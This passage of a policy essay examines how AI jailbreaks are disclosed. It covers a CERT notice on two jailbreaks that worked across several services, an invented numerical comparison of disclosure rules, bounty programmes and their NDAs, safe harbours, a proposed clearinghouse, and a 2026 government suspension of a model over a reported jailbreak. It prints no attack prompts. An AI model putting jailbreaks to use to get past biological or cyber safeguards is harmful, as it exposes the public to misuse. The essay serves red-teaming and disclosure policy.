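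Coordinated disclosure puts pressure on developers to fix a flaw because the finder can publish it later. A developer that expects the details to appear in 90 days has a reason to finish the repair by then. If the finder has signed an agreement not to publish, the developer has no such deadline.

Jailbreaks have already gone through coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports of software flaws from finders to vendors since 1988. Its notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other services with almost the same wording. The centre notified most of the developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice, which credits both finders, on 25 April, so most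 developers had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

The notice also shows that the public may learn little about repairs. According to the centre, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the notice includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, so a reader can't tell which of the other companies made changes.

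The effect of partial publication depends on what the researcher withholds. *ADVERSA*, for example, leaves out the prompts that worked but comes with the testing software, including a model trained to write attacks. Few people have the hardware and knowledge to run such a model, so this kind of release helps skilled readers much more than it helps people who copy prompts from forums.

### A worked example

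The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 skilled people and 100,000 ordinary people would misuse a certain jailbreak if they had it, and that a researcher has just found it. One measure of harmful access over the next year is

person-days = people who can use the jailbreak × days until the developer blocks it

The four rules might then work out as follows:

- **Secrecy:** 1% of the skilled people, or 10, rediscover the jailbreak and can use it for all 365 days.
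- **Private report:** the same 10 people have it, but the developer fixes the flaw after 30 days.
- **Partial publication:** a general description lets another 40 skilled people work out the jailbreak, and the publicity leads the developer to fix it after 20 days.
- **Full disclosure:** the developer fixes the flaw after 10 days, but until then half of the skilled people and 5% of the ordinary people use it, which makes 5,500 users.

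The table also gives the results if 20% of the skilled people rediscover the jailbreak instead of 1%.

| Rule | Person-days at 1% rediscovery | Person-days at 20% rediscovery | Share held by the skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3,650 | 73,000 | 100% |
| Private report, fixed in 30 days | 300 | 6,000 | 100% |
| Private report, ignored | 3,650 | 73,000 | 100% |
| Partial publication | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |
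| Full disclosure | 55,000 | 55,000 | 9% |

Full disclosure leads to the fastest repair and by far the most equal access, with skilled people holding only 9% of it. But assuming 1% rediscovery, it also produces over 180 times as much harmful access as a private report that the developer acts on. The people at risk don't benefit from access being spread more equally among attackers.

Limiting access to a few people isn't reliably safer, though. If 20% of skilled people rediscover the jailbreak, secrecy produces more access than full disclosure does, and all of it goes to skilled people. The two rules produce equal access when about 15% of skilled people rediscover it.

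Secrecy looks even worse if only skilled people can do damage, as may be nearly true for biological weapons. Full disclosure then produces 5,000 person-days of access by skilled people, and secrecy produces more than that if at least 14 of the 1,000 skilled people find the jailbreak themselves. Reporting the jailbreak privately and fixing it in 30 days does far better than either if 1% of skilled people find it, but if 20% do, this produces 6,000 person-days, slightly more than full disclosure.

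Partial publication does slightly better than the private report at 20% rediscovery, because many skilled people have the jailbreak anyway and publicity is assumed to speed up the repair. If the developer still took 30 days, partial publication would produce 7,200 person-days and do worse than the private report.

An ignored private report has the same effect as secrecy. A researcher who gets only an automated reply, like the one Barton-Cooper got from xAI, may threaten to publish, but carrying out the threat can increase harmful access. If the researcher publishes after the developer has ignored the report for 90 days, then at 20% rediscovery the wait produces 18,000 person-days of harmful access and publication adds 55,000. The total is 73,000, the same as a year of silence. At 1%, publishing after 90 days produces about 15 times as much harmful access as staying silent. The threat is therefore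 most useful if developers believe it and researchers rarely have to act on it.

The example assumes a hosted model. If the model were open-weight, the 5,500 users could keep the jailbreak all year, and full disclosure would produce about two million person-days.

The example counts people and days, not harm, and it assumes that everyone who rediscovers the jailbreak does so on the first day. The missing percentage is the share of attackers who would find one particular flaw. It can't be taken from the software studies of rediscovery, because they measured how many flaws a second person reported.

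Some companies think that rediscovery is becoming more common. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that its Claude models find in their products, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company said that if one model could find a flaw, another was increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, which also looks for flaws in other companies' software, plans to cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

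A shorter deadline also makes sense in the worked example. At 20% rediscovery, publishing after a report has been ignored for 30 days instead of 90 reduces the total from 73,000 to 61,000. But Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets deadlines for flaws that the company reports to others. It doesn't generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, so someone who jailbreaks Claude can't use it to hold the company to a 30-day deadline.

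### What developers offer people who report jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks that get past their safeguards against biological misuse, and both require confidentiality. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new one. Accepted participants get free access to a model with its current safeguards and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. They sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that allows them to say they are taking part but not to reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever they submit.

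In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for the earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

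OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as attacks that hijack someone's AI agent. When OpenAI (2026) launched it in March, the company excluded jailbreaks and invited interested researchers to apply for its private campaigns. OpenAI can pay more for a conventional software flaw than for a jailbreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes the increase, announced in November, but the $172,000 maximum is for exceptional findings. The usual base reward for a critical flaw is at most $30,000, less than the biology bounty.

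Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company treats cyber and biology differently because it came under strong outside pressure over cyber. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, which is consistent with that explanation. But a biological jailbreak could contribute to a much deadlier attack, which would be a reason for more caution with biology.

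Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no vulnerability disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. Someone who finds a jailbreak in one of their models can use a general feedback form, write to a safety address or look for a personal contact.

Contacts therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI sent invitations to a list of trusted biology testers for its GPT-5.5 bounty, and a student with no affiliation to put on the application form may struggle to join them. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to rely on people they know. This inequality differs from the one in the distributive objection because it concerns who can get a flaw repaired. It also makes everyone less safe, because the flaw stays open to attackers if the developer never reads the student's report.

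### Why developers want confidentiality

The most obvious reason for confidentiality is that attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. In its bounty for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to agree with it on when to publish, to prevent harm to its customers and others, but says it fully supports their right to publish.

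Anthropic's biology programme keeps jailbreaks confidential even after a fix, which that reason doesn't explain. A better explanation may be that fixes are often incomplete. An older OpenAI notice on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If a fix blocks only one version of a technique, published details may help an attacker find another. The technique may also still work on other companies' models. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential than if it is already public.

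An NDA also protects the test materials. A list of harmful biological questions could show an attacker what to ask, and details of the safety classifiers could help someone evade them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the present agreements go beyond these purposes and protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, usually by criteria they don't publish. A participant who thinks a company has underrated a dangerous finding can't show it to anyone else. It's also unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one company may warn another with the same problem.

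Some people stay out of the programmes because they would have to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested in the work but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and doubts that anyone should have to sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also warn governments and other affected developers at any time. This would meet most of the companies' legitimate concerns. A general description might still help a few skilled attackers, but the flaw would usually have been fixed by then.

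### Legal protection for testers

People who look for jailbreaks may violate the developer's usage policies just by asking for harmful answers. A **safe harbour** is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its systems in good faith and report what they find.

Anthropic makes this promise in the May 2026 terms of its bounty for software flaws. It expects researchers to avoid harming users, to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and to report it without threats. But jailbreaks are out of scope for that bounty, and the terms give a separate email address for reporting them. Someone who jailbreaks Claude and writes to that address can't be sure the promise covers them.

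Anthropic's promise has other limits. The company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its conditions exclude anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. Researchers could still lose their accounts under the terms, and they could still be prosecuted because a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues called on developers to protect good-faith researchers from account suspensions as well as legal action. Losing an account can end a project even if nobody sues. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and better ways to share reports among everyone affected.

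Legal uncertainty favours people with money and status, because a company's researchers can ask its lawyers what they may do, while a hobbyist has to guess. It does little to stop criminals, who break the usage policies anyway. A clear safe harbour would therefore mostly encourage honest people without lawyers. Some attackers might claim to be researchers after a developer caught them, but that would be hard to believe if they had extracted far more than a test required and reported nothing.

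### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

A good disclosure programme at one company doesn't help much if a jailbreak also works on five other companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports year-round, check submitters' identities, and grade each jailbreak against a standard that all the leading developers helped write. It would notify the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time and give the developers limited time to respond. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how quickly each model's flaws were fixed.

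A student without contacts would gain most from this, because their report would go into the same queue as one from a well-known laboratory. Publishing the figures would also put pressure on slow developers without giving attackers a working prompt.

The clearinghouse would hold unrepaired jailbreaks that spies and criminals would want to steal, and every additional developer or official who receives a report could leak it. Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them, and an agency might be tempted to do the same with a jailbreak. The finder would later be free to publish, which would limit how long the agency could keep it secret, at least for hosted models. Identity checks would also put off people who prefer to stay anonymous, including some hobbyists who now post their findings on X.

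Parts of such a system already exist. The CERT Coordination Center handled the two jailbreaks in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about vulnerabilities. In July 2026, academics at six US universities released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. A developer that ignores its own safety inbox could also ignore the centre, but the centre could then publish a notice, as it did in 2025, and there would be a record that the developer had not responded.

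### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon took its finding about Fable 5 to the US government, following none of the usual disclosure rules. Within about a day, nobody could use the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about the vulnerabilities and exploit code its researchers had got from Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

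It isn't certain whether Amazon told the Commerce Department or Anthropic first. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) states that Amazon told the department first, but Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune on 15 June, found it unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the tests were Amazon's own idea. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

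Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor, and its cloud division was a launch partner of Project Glasswing, so it certainly had contacts at the company. If Amazon did go to the government first, it can't have been because it had no way to report to Anthropic.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the White House adviser David Sacks said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Most of these details come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

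That evening the government placed both models under export controls. Anthropic could no longer provide them to foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including some of its own staff. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### How serious the finding was

Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said defenders need AI to help them in exactly this way. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to withdraw the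 controls, arguing that other models could do similar work.

A government official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

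Anthropic's case is stronger on the public evidence, since others can repeat its comparison. Anthropic also says that the government's own testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government may still have known something it didn't disclose.

An agreed severity scale might have narrowed the dispute. The Frontier Model Forum has since released the first version of such a scale for cyber jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. But a government could still reject a company's own score, so somebody independent would have to apply the scale.

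### What the repair did, and who paid for it

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. The classifier does block the technique, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first release too restrictive.

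The repair probably took little away from attackers. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models it had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. An attacker could also have used a competitor's model throughout the suspension.

Most of the disruption fell on honest users. The Miami Herald reports that businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost, without warning, a system they had built into their daily work. British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. After the model came back, programmers had to deal with more false alarms.

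The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, several days before the public could use Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned. Under rules meant to protect American security, a selected group therefore regained the more dangerous model before a hospital abroad could use either one.

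The government gained a promise of earlier access to Anthropic's most capable models and their safeguards, so that it can test them before release. Outside researchers gained the open programme for cyber jailbreaks and a team that monitors reports around the clock. The people the suspension was supposed to protect gained a defence against one technique, which protects them little if other models can do the same work.

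Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. The order may also encourage companies to contact the government about competitors, since doing so can evidently take a rival's product off the market. A private report to Anthropic could have led to the same classifier without the hospitals losing access, if Anthropic had acted on it. The government says Anthropic dismissed the problem, and the public record doesn't show what the company would have done without the order.
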